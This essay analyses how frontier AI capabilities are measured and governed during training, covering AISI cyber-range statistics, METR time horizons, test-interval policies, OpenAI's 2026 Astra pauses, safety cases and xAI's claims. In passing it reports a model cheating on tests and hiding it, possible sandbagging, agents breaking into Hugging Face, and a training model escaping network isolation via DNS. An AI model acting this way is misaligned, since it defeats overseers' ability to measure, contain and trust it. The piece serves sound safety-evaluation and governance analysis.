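Claude Mythos Preview is a rare public case of a frontier model that an outside institute tested at more than one checkpoint. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the early checkpoint was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10.

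The success rate doubled, but the numbers are small. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance would produce a difference at least this large. The checkpoints succeeded in 9 of their 20 combined attempts. If they were equally able, each of the 167,960 ways to choose 9 successful attempts from 20 would be equally likely. In 62,120 of these, the successes are split between the checkpoints at least as unevenly as 3 and 6. The probability, or p-value, is therefore 62,120 ÷ 167,960, or about 0.37. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they treat a difference as established.

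The checkpoints may still have differed in ability. Taken separately, 3 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and 6 in 10 with a rate from about 26% to 88%. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, a comparison with ten attempts each would show a statistically significant difference at the 0.05 level only about one time in eight.

The number of attempts each checkpoint needs is roughly

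n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates, and the factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 0.05 level. For 30% and 60%, n is 7.85 × 0.45 ÷ 0.09, or about 40. Smaller differences need many more attempts:

| True success rates | Attempts per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | about 40 |
| 30% and 50% | about 90 |
| 30% and 40% | about 350 |
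| 30% and 35% | about 1,400 |

Forty attempts need not be very expensive. On a harder AISI network, the median attempt by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Forty such attempts would cost about $6,700, and testers with enough computers could run them at the same time. This is a tiny expense for a frontier developer, so running only ten attempts is hard to justify when an important decision depends on the result.

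Counting the steps a model completes usually gives more information per attempt than counting only complete successes. The early checkpoint completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. AISI charted the newer checkpoint's steps but did not state the average, and anyone with the individual results could make a much better comparison.

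AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, models an industrial site. The early checkpoint never completed it, while the newer one did in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI reports 0 of 10 for every other model. If that includes the early checkpoint, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.21 for Cooling Tower alone. Across both networks, the early checkpoint would have succeeded in 3 of 20 attempts and the newer one in 9 of 20, for a p-value of about 0.08. That suggests the newer checkpoint is better, but it doesn't meet the usual threshold of 0.05.

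Epoch AI also combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. The early checkpoint scored close to GPT-5.5, which completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version was about seven months ahead of the trend in earlier models, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The index includes AISI's networks, so it is not independent evidence, and not every test covered both versions. The improvement was still probably real, but 3 and 6 successes are too few to show that the success rate doubled.

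It is also unclear what caused the improvement. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the newer checkpoint was the one Anthropic gave to partners. AISI calls it a later iteration of the same model but does not describe the training between the two, so an observer can't use this pair to estimate how much a given amount of further training adds.

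### What METR could measure in an early version

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, also evaluated the early Mythos checkpoint. Its main measure is the time horizon, the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success. METR calculates this by estimating how long each task takes a human expert and fitting a curve that relates this time to the model's chance of success. A time horizon of two hours therefore refers to tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the model works on them.

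METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first tries the model on a small set of development tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set. Keeping the sets separate prevents METR from tuning the scaffold to the test tasks. Afterwards, reviewers look for cheating and check whether the model had enough tokens.

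The roughly 1,000 attempts should take about a day, but restarts and reviews stretch the process to at least one or two weeks. If the developer keeps training in the meantime, the model will have changed by the time the results arrive. In a 90-day run, two weeks is about 16% of the training time.

In May 2026 METR added the early Mythos checkpoint to its chart, with a warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives the estimate as at least 16 hours and explains that only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long. When a model solves nearly every task, METR has too few failures to estimate the upper end of the curve reliably. The result is reasonable evidence that the early checkpoint was already very capable, but it can't show how much better the April version was, because both could be above the 16-hour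 limit.

Even below the limit, the uncertainty can be large. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. A checkpoint with an estimate of 16 hours would not be clearly better, because 16 hours is well within that interval.

Running each task more often would help only a little. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third every time and failed another third every time. Repeating those tasks would add almost no information, but new tasks of the same length would. AISI's comparison has the same limit, because even 40 attempts per checkpoint would show only which checkpoint was better at attacking that one network.

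A useful report of a checkpoint's score includes the numbers of tasks and attempts, an interval that reflects both, and the checkpoint, scaffold and token limit used. AISI limited attempts on The Last Ones to 100 million tokens. The early checkpoint was still making progress at that limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

### When a score changes for other reasons

Later checkpoints have been trained on more text, which may include the test questions and their answers. If it does, the score rises partly because the model has memorized solutions. SWE-bench Verified is vulnerable to this because its software projects and their fixes are public. Developers can search the training data for test questions, but they can easily miss paraphrases and translations. New or private questions are safer. METR uses private tasks, and when a company runs an open model for these tests,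 METR requires it not to keep any data.

A model can also look up answers during the test. Qin and colleagues searched 24,000 logs of base models and found that 0.07% contained an apparent attempt to find a solution online. Even if all these attempts had succeeded, they would have added at most 0.23 points to any model's score. The search covered only what the models did during the test, so it can't rule out answers memorized in training.

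Cheating can be a much larger problem in finished models. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the test software, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. According to The Decoder, its time horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the attempts in which it cheated, and METR considered neither figure reliable. Two equally skilled checkpoints could get very different scores if RL had made one more inclined to cheat. Testers should therefore publish the score with and without the suspicious attempts.

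A model may also deliberately underperform, particularly if it recognises the test, so a low score doesn't prove that it lacks an ability.

Saturated tests hide progress because scores are already close to the maximum. On AISI's separate hacking tasks, recent models did so well that AISI could calculate time horizons only by limiting the models to 2.5 million tokens per task. Even with that limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time. The limit keeps results comparable between models, but AISI acknowledges that the results understate what the models can do. A developer testing its own checkpoints needs one score under fixed conditions to measure change, and another with a generous token allowance to find out what the model can do.

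Harder tests may not stay useful for long either. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a well-defended simulated network, but models solved it the first time AISI used it, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported in December. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed attempt, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The success rate therefore doesn't distinguish the two Astra models, but time and cost do. The median attempt took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and $429, both more than two and a half times the figures for GPT-6.2 Astra.

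AISI calls these results a floor because better scaffolds or larger budgets could improve them. But Help Net Security reports that a misconfigured router also made the test easier than AISI had intended, by giving the models a better starting position. If AISI fixes the router, a lower score from a later checkpoint would not necessarily mean the model had lost any ability.

Changes to the analysis can have the same effect. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction lowered time horizons by up to 20% for recent models and by less for older ones. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the results become more sensitive to modelling assumptions as models approach the limit of the test. Someone who compared an old figure for one checkpoint with a corrected figure for the next could have mistaken the correction for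 slower progress.

The best way to avoid mistaking a change in the test for a change in the model is to keep one older checkpoint as a reference and retest it whenever the scaffold, the tasks or the analysis changes. If its score moves by five points, the test has changed, and the tester shouldn't credit a newer checkpoint with those five points. This requires one more evaluation each time, and it works only while the reference solves some of the tasks but not all.

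## Deciding when safety tests are due during training, and when to pause

During RL, a frontier model now runs programs and uses tools, so it can act on computers before its training ends. A company that tests for dangerous abilities only before release assumes that a model can do little harm until then, which was reasonable when models only wrote text. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing them on a hacking test called ExploitGym.

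Employees also use a model long before customers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During internal deployment, employees can give the model access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A thief who copied a checkpoint could also use it before release.

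The developer therefore needs to know about a dangerous ability before giving the model the access that would make the ability harmful. But a full round of tests can take weeks, so the developer can't test every checkpoint and needs a rule for when the next round is due.

### Effective compute and the interval between tests

Early policies tied tests to effective compute, which counts improvements in methods as extra compute. If a run uses twice as much compute as the last one, and its methods get twice as much out of each operation, its effective compute is four times as high. The gain from methods is hard to measure directly. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, proposed estimating effective compute from results such as the loss, by calculating how much compute the old methods would have needed to match them. Many studies have found that loss falls as a power law in compute, with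 an exponent of about 0.05. At that rate, four times the effective compute lowers the loss by about 7%.

Suppose a new run lasts 90 days at constant speed and will end with ten times the effective compute of the last model the company tested. It matches the old model on day 9. After that, the rule determines the test dates:

| Test at every | Days on which tests are due | Largest growth between tests | Growth from last test to end of run |
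|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 18, 36 and 72 | 2x | 1.25x |
| 4x | 36 | 4x | 2.5x |
| 6x | 54 | 6x | 1.7x |

Under the 4x rule, the developer tests once and then trains for another 54 days, because the next test would be due at 16x but the run ends at 10x. With a rule based on multiples, most tests fall early in a run, when each doubling takes only days.

How far an ability can rise in one interval depends on the task. Suppose a model fails at each step of a cyberattack with a probability that falls with the square root of effective compute, so that four times the compute halves it. The square root is an assumption for the sake of the example. If the model fails 5% of the time at each step when it is tested, its chance of completing the whole attack changes as follows:

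| Effective compute since the test | Failure at each step | Success in 20 steps | Success in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.0% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 2x | 3.5% | 49% | 2.7% |
| 4x | 2.5% | 60% | 8.0% |
| 6x | 2.0% | 66% | 12.7% |

Over a 4x interval, each attempt at the long attack becomes about thirteen times as likely to succeed. With ten attempts per test, the developer would have only a 6% chance of seeing any success at the first test, but a 56% chance at the second. It could easily go from no sign of the ability to clear evidence of it from one test to the next.

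Some abilities may appear faster than this. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites evidence that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. It argues that risk could therefore conceivably change within a threefold increase, which would make a 4x interval between tests unsafe. This one early ability is weak evidence about how quickly hacking or biology skills appear, but it shows that testing at a fixed interval doesn't guarantee safety.

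Developers can compensate by setting the alarm below the dangerous level. Anthropic's 2023 policy aimed for a safety buffer of 6x effective compute. A model that scored just under the alarm on one test would have 4x as much effective compute by the next, and would need another 1.5x to become dangerous. In the 90-day example, if that next test fell on day 36, the model would reach the dangerous level on day 54, leaving 18 days to finish the tests and respond. The buffer works only if developers know how the ability grows with compute, and they often don't for rare abilities or ones that appear suddenly.

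The later stages of training are a more serious problem for these rules. The mid-training stage of ZGCM-1 and the RL that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero both brought large gains for a small fraction of the compute used in pretraining. Neither stage would have come close to setting off a test triggered only by a doubling of compute. A measure based on loss would probably also miss most of the gain from RL. Developers should also test at the end of each stage and whenever they give the model new tools, regardless of how much compute they have used.

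### What the companies have promised

Frontier safety policies usually include tests before deployment, during training and after deployment, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes. The promises about training have become less exact:

| Policy | When tests are due during training | Response to the most dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 draft | At least every 2x in effective compute | Stop development until safeguards reduce the risk |
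| OpenAI, 2025 | At a checkpoint OpenAI selects, if it forecasts severe risk before release | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Every 4x in effective compute, and every three months | Pause if abilities outrun safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Risk reports every few months | No general promise to pause alone |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Every 6x in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | Apply a response plan |
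| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Often enough for an alert to come before the dangerous level | Review and approve a response plan |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set the shortest interval between safety tests. It required the company to fine-tune each test version for the dangerous ability being tested and measure that ability with and without safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version it applied to Astra, sets no fixed interval between safety tests. If forecasts suggest severe risk during development, OpenAI "will select an appropriate checkpoint". The framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before deployment and suitable security during development. A Critical model also needs safeguards against severe harm during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. If a model has Critical abilities in cybersecurity,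 biology or AI self-improvement, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

The framework contains no such standard. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises this gap and argues that the framework as a whole isn't much of a commitment. The framework also lets OpenAI choose which checkpoints to test, so an outsider can't tell from it whether a test is overdue.

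In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if a model's capabilities surpassed the company's ability to control them, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. In its new policy, Anthropic argues that one developer pausing while others went ahead without strong safeguards "could result in a world that is less safe". Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

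Google DeepMind replaced its 6x compute interval with alert thresholds, which are test scores at which a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. According to wording quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, when a model reaches a threshold, internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve the response plan. Alert thresholds are more flexible than a compute interval and can cover RL, but outsiders can't check whether the company tests often enough.

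### Astra and the pauses of 2026

The best public example of such a decision concerns GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, and it published no scores.

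A model reaches that level if it can find unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

The finding came less than four weeks before the release began, when Astra was already in use inside the company. OpenAI then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new, stricter security requirements, and began to monitor all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

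On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical level and gave some of its evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra took control of the software far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

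This is good evidence of a large increase in ability, but it is less conclusive about the first condition, which requires success against "many" critical systems. In its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI did not state what score would have counted as Critical, how earlier checkpoints had done, or how far along training was when the tests began. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Astra crossed the threshold days or months before OpenAI noticed.

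Three separate events led to the pauses: the Hugging Face break-in, Astra's test results and, in September, a model reaching the internet during training. OpenAI has said that Astra was not involved in the break-in.

| When, in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the break-in | Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | The break-in |
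| For two weeks, some time after the break-in | RL on its latest models meant for deployment, including some Astra training | Mainly the break-in |
| From 7 August | Internal Astra work below the new security standard | Astra's test results |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned RL run, for a future version of Astra | Higher standards for the training environment, and more evidence of alignment |
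| From 20 September, for 11 days | Training and testing of its most capable models | A model in training had reached the internet |

OpenAI's explanations for the two-week pause differ slightly. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave both the break-in and Astra's results as reasons for slowing down. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 1 September, however, it wrote that it had paused this training after the break-in to make its training infrastructure more secure. This later statement is the better guide because it is more specific and concerns the pause itself. OpenAI did not give the pause's exact dates, which would show whether it began before the company had Astra's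 scores.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI fully followed its own rule. Some Astra training continued in August under the new controls, while a significant number of other tasks waited for OpenAI to move them to more secure systems. The company evidently judged each task separately instead of halting all development. That may have been sensible, but without a published Critical standard, nobody outside the company can check whether the controls met it. On 18 August, OpenAI still described revising its framework as future work.

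### Safety cases before a run continues

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases for frontier AI in terms of deployment, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies them to development, which includes training and fine-tuning. Under the broader definition, a developer would have to explain why continuing a training run is safe before continuing it.

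On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only RL training, not internal or external deployment.

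Alignment is one of three kinds of protection the documentation has to cover. The developer should look for faulty training tasks that reward cheating, repair them, and penalise models that exploit them. It should also track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set a rate at which further training is blocked. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because the model could learn to make it look good.

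For containment, the developer should use checkpoints from frontier runs to help attack its own sandboxes, the closed environments in which models run. It should also store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter. Finally, it should use live monitoring, with a deadline for answering urgent alerts. If nobody responds in time, the run pauses automatically.

According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. The reviewers include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect. OpenAI was still introducing these rules internally when it published them.

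A safety case handles one weakness of test intervals well, because the developer has to justify continuing training even if no score has crossed a threshold. But its value depends on how complete the argument is. Eight days before the proposal, a research model in training used a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address system, to get around its network isolation and gain limited internet access. This happened after OpenAI strengthened isolation in August and restarted its largest run. A safety case that relied on the August controls would have been wrong about that path.

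By 18 November, OpenAI was using safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. IT之家 also describes a "Control Room" that can stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. That doesn't include the time someone needs to notice the problem and give the order, which will often be longer.

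On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers adopt common capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each one. The first threshold would concern whether developers can still reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI would set the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other tests.

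One advantage of perplexity as a trigger is that a developer can forecast a model's loss, and therefore its perplexity, before a pretraining run, so it could prepare safeguards months before the model reaches the threshold. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

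### What the law requires before training ends

The laws in Europe and the United States mostly regulate risk management and disclosure. They do not require a test every time compute doubles or a pause when a model reaches a particular score.

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. On the main estimate for Astra, 100,000 chips would pass the threshold in about 32 hours, so the developer can be required to notify the Commission long before a run ends. The Act also requires developers of such models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

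The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, is more specific about training. Companies that sign it commit to lighter tests at trigger points throughout a model's life. These points can be based on time, training compute, stage of development or access to tools. Companies also commit to continue development only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable under criteria set in advance. This comes closest to a legal duty to pause, but each company chooses its own trigger points and criteria.

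California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning and RL. It also covers developers that have started a run and intend to use that much. Astra would pass this amount in about 13 days on the main estimate. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, secure unreleased models and manage the risks of using models internally. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. A developer could comply without publishing a rule for mid-run tests if its framework covered the required subjects.

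New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets the European and Californian rules, mainly covers models it has deployed externally. It also covers some internally deployed models because they might get around oversight. During the months of training before deployment, a company's own policy currently matters more than these laws.

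### Cost, false alarms and self-testing

Developers object that frequent tests and pauses take too much compute and time. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model's output takes roughly 20% as much compute as generating it. If 64 of 80 chips generate attempts during RL, as in the experiments of Khatri and colleagues, monitoring would need the equivalent of about 13 more chips, a substantial increase of 16%. An 11-day pause takes up about 12% of a 90-day schedule, though the company can use the chips for other work during the pause.

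Judging by the price of AISI's network tests, testing costs far less than either, and an early result gives the developer time to prepare safeguards while training continues. The cost of tests is therefore a poor reason to wait until release. A better objection is that a pause puts the developer at a competitive disadvantage, which is the reason Anthropic gave for changing its policy. OpenAI cited the burden of its own September pause as a reason for common standards. Such standards would help only if companies could verify that their rivals were following them.

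False alarms are unavoidable if a monitor has to catch nearly every dangerous action. DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million attempts during its training run. If a monitor wrongly raised an urgent alert for one attempt in 100,000, a run of that size would produce 53 false alerts in about eight days. OpenAI reduces the number by monitoring in several stages. Detectors that use little compute check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more capable systems.

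OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging something. If its teams can't show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A false alarm resolved in that time doesn't have to stop the run, but a real attack could continue for up to an hour, so the most dangerous actions need an automatic stop.

A false alarm about a capability threshold is more disruptive, because it can delay a whole model. Astra's case supports acting before the evidence is complete. OpenAI tightened its controls when it could not rule out the Critical level, and 25 days later it confirmed that Astra had reached that level. We can't tell from one case how often such early warnings will be right.

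Another objection is that the developer designs the tests, runs them and decides what they mean. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations under the 2025 framework, but the company's leadership makes the final decision, overseen by a board committee. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI until he resigned, argues that the company mostly fixes problems after they appear, which makes failures certain (Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*). Events from July to September support him to some extent, since the company announced major changes to isolation after the first incident and still had a second. Safety cases are a partial answer, because they require evidence before a run continues.

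On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four outside organisations that study AI models. Their first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Depending on the assessment, they can receive checkpoints, source code, training data and access to OpenAI's researchers. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months. One claim it will examine is that training did not give models a reason to undermine their developers.

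Using outside assessors is much better than relying on the company alone, but they have no announced power to stop a run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the agreements but objects that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

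## Checking public claims about models still in training

Laws and company policies require little disclosure before release, so most news about an unfinished model comes from the developer's executives, its suppliers or unnamed insiders who chose to speak. Outsiders can seldom test their claims at the time, but they can work out exactly what each claim means and later compare it with what happened.

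Six questions are enough to check most claims. The last column of the table below applies them to a post by Elon Musk from 28 June 2026. NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk Unveils Grok 4.5 Private Beta, Claims AI Rivals Claude Opus* (2026) reproduces the post, in which Musk wrote that Grok 4.5 was in private testing at SpaceX and Tesla, that early results were "close to, perhaps exceeding Opus", and that RL was still improving the model significantly.

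| Question | Why it matters | Musk's post |
|---|---|---|
| Which stage of training? | Mid-training and RL can add more than the rest of pretraining | RL, but not how much was left |
| Which checkpoint? | Two versions under one name can differ greatly | Not stated |
| Which test and settings? | Tools, token limits and repeated attempts change scores | None named |
| Compared with what? | Rivals replace their models every few months | "Opus", without a version number |
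| Who measured it? | A developer can choose the tests it does well on | Probably the company; nobody outside had published scores |
| What does the speaker gain? | Good news helps to win customers and investors | SpaceX was selling Grok, and had agreed to buy Cursor, whose data it used in training, for $60 billion |

The post is clear only about the training stage, which is still useful to know because a model in RL is much closer to release than one in pretraining. But "Opus" could mean any of several Anthropic models. When the company released Grok 4.5 ten days later, it compared it with Opus 4.8, and by mid-August the relevant comparison was Opus 5.

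### xAI's claims and what became of them

xAI is the best company for checking such claims because Musk comments on its training runs as they happen. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and the company now calls itself SpaceXAI. The scores below are from the Artificial Analysis index.

| Date in 2026 | Claim | Outcome by the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January | Grok 5 is in training | Not released |
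| 7 January (reported) | Grok 5 might be "nearly perfect" on Humanity's Last Exam | No result, because the model is not out |
| April | Seven models are in training at once, the largest with 10 trillion parameters | The largest released model with an announced size has 2.1 trillion |
| 25 May | A model with 1.5 trillion parameters has finished training and will be out in 2 to 3 weeks | Released as Grok 4.5 on 8 July; scored 56 |
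| 28 June | A new model "trained from scratch" will follow every month this year | Releases in August and September, then none |
| 17 July | A model with about 2 trillion parameters will soon finish initial training | Released as Grok 4.7 on 21 September |
| 28 July | Grok 4.6 will be out around 7 August | Released on 12 August; scored 61 |
| 2 September | Grok 4.7 will be out in ten days | Released nine days late |
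| 10 November | Grok 4.8 is in RL, and Grok 5 should beat Claude Opus 5.5 within 2 or 3 months | Grok 4.8 in limited testing; Grok 5 not yet due |

Three Grok releases each took between 1.5 and 3 times as long as forecast. In the post of 25 May, which RBC-Ukraine's *Маск готує реліз Grok V9-Medium* (2026) reproduces in English, Musk predicted that the model would be released in 14 to 21 days, and it took 44. In late July, according to tbreak's *Grok 4.6 and 4.7*, he predicted about 10 days for Grok 4.6, and it took 15. The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 47 model in 10 days to outpace rivals* reported a forecast of 10 days for Grok 4.7, and Deutscher's *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (2026) reported the launch 19 days later.

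Three forecasts by Musk are a small sample, but all three were too early, so doubling the wait he predicts next is more sensible than accepting it. His forecast of 10 November would put Grok 5 in January or February 2027, and doubling the wait moves that to between March and May.

At first, xAI released models at close to the promised monthly pace. Grok 4.6 came 35 days after Grok 4.5, and Grok 4.7 came 40 days after that. But 69 days after Grok 4.7, Grok 4.8 still had no public release date. Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026) described it then as reportedly still in beta testing, with no published test results. Musk said that rewriting the software for RL and for running the model had taken extra time. Grok 4.6 probably wasn't trained from scratch, because it had the same number of parameters as Grok 4.5, and xAI attributed its gains to a longer run of supplemental training, better data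 and an improved training recipe.

**Grok 5.** In January xAI (2026) announced that Grok 5 was "currently in training". On 20 May Willison (2026) quoted SpaceX's share prospectus, which also described the model as in training, at the company's Colossus II site. In November Musk still said Grok 5 was two or three months away.

One continuous run of ten months would be longer than Epoch AI's estimate of the longest sensible run. xAI more likely restarted the run, changed the design, or uses the name for whichever large model it plans to release next, but it has not said which. The statement "Grok 5 is in training" was therefore good evidence that xAI was working on a large model, but almost no evidence about when the model would be ready.

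It is also unclear what happened to the largest models in the April claim. *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) reports that SpaceX's prospectus said the next generation would grow to "multiple trillions of parameters". Grok 4.7, with 2.1 trillion, only just fits that description. A model of 10 trillion parameters may still be in training, may have become part of Grok 5, or may have been dropped.

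Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions in many fields. Musk said Grok 5 might be nearly perfect on it and would probably point out errors in the questions. The word "might" makes the claim hard to disprove. The two predictions also conflict somewhat, because if the answer key were wrong on 5% of the questions, a model that always answered correctly would score 95%.

Musk added that Grok 4 had scored about 52%, excluding questions with images. There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam* lists a company-reported score of 44.4% for Grok 4 Heavy, a costlier version. Both figures could be right if the second includes the image questions, so scores are hard to compare without knowing the test settings. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% using tools, which is much higher than either Grok 4 figure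 but well short of nearly perfect.

Musk's claims about how good his models are have been more accurate than the dates he gives. CNA's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* quotes him calling Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model". The company's own chart showed it ahead of Opus 4.8 on several tests, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that the company did not claim Grok 4.5 beat its rivals' largest and latest models.

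An outside measurement of the next version, Grok 4.6, was also favourable. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) reports a score of 61, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind Claude Fable 5 at 62 and Claude Opus 5 at 63. This was a gain of 5 points over Grok 4.5 in just over a month. The model evidently did have room to improve when Musk said in June that training was still improving it, though some of the 5 points came from new data and methods.

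Musk's claim that Grok 4.7 would surpass all existing models is harder to judge. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 one day after Grok 4.7, and in November Musk rated Opus 5.5 above the unfinished Grok 4.8. Comparing scores from different months can also be misleading. GPT-6 Astra scored about 57 on the Artificial Analysis index in November, lower than Grok 4.6 in August, but the company sometimes revises the index, and only scores from the same version are comparable.

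### How much of the cluster a model gets

xAI's January announcement also put its computing at more than one million "H100 GPU equivalents" by the end of 2025. An equivalent is a unit of speed, so this isn't a count of chips. By peak speed in BF16, one GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s, and 400,000 of them would make up the million.

The company said it trained Grok 4.5 on tens of thousands of GB300 chips. If that means between 20,000 and 100,000, the run used the equivalent of 50,000 to 250,000 H100s, or 5% to 25% of the January total. An estimate of the model's training compute based on the whole cluster would have been 4 to 20 times too high.

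xAI used the rest of the computing to train other models and serve its own users, and it also rents out capacity at the same sites. Anthropic agreed in May to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity at both Colossus sites until May 2029, though either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. A growing cluster is therefore weak evidence that the next Grok will get more compute, because a rival may be using the new chips.

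### Finding the original statement

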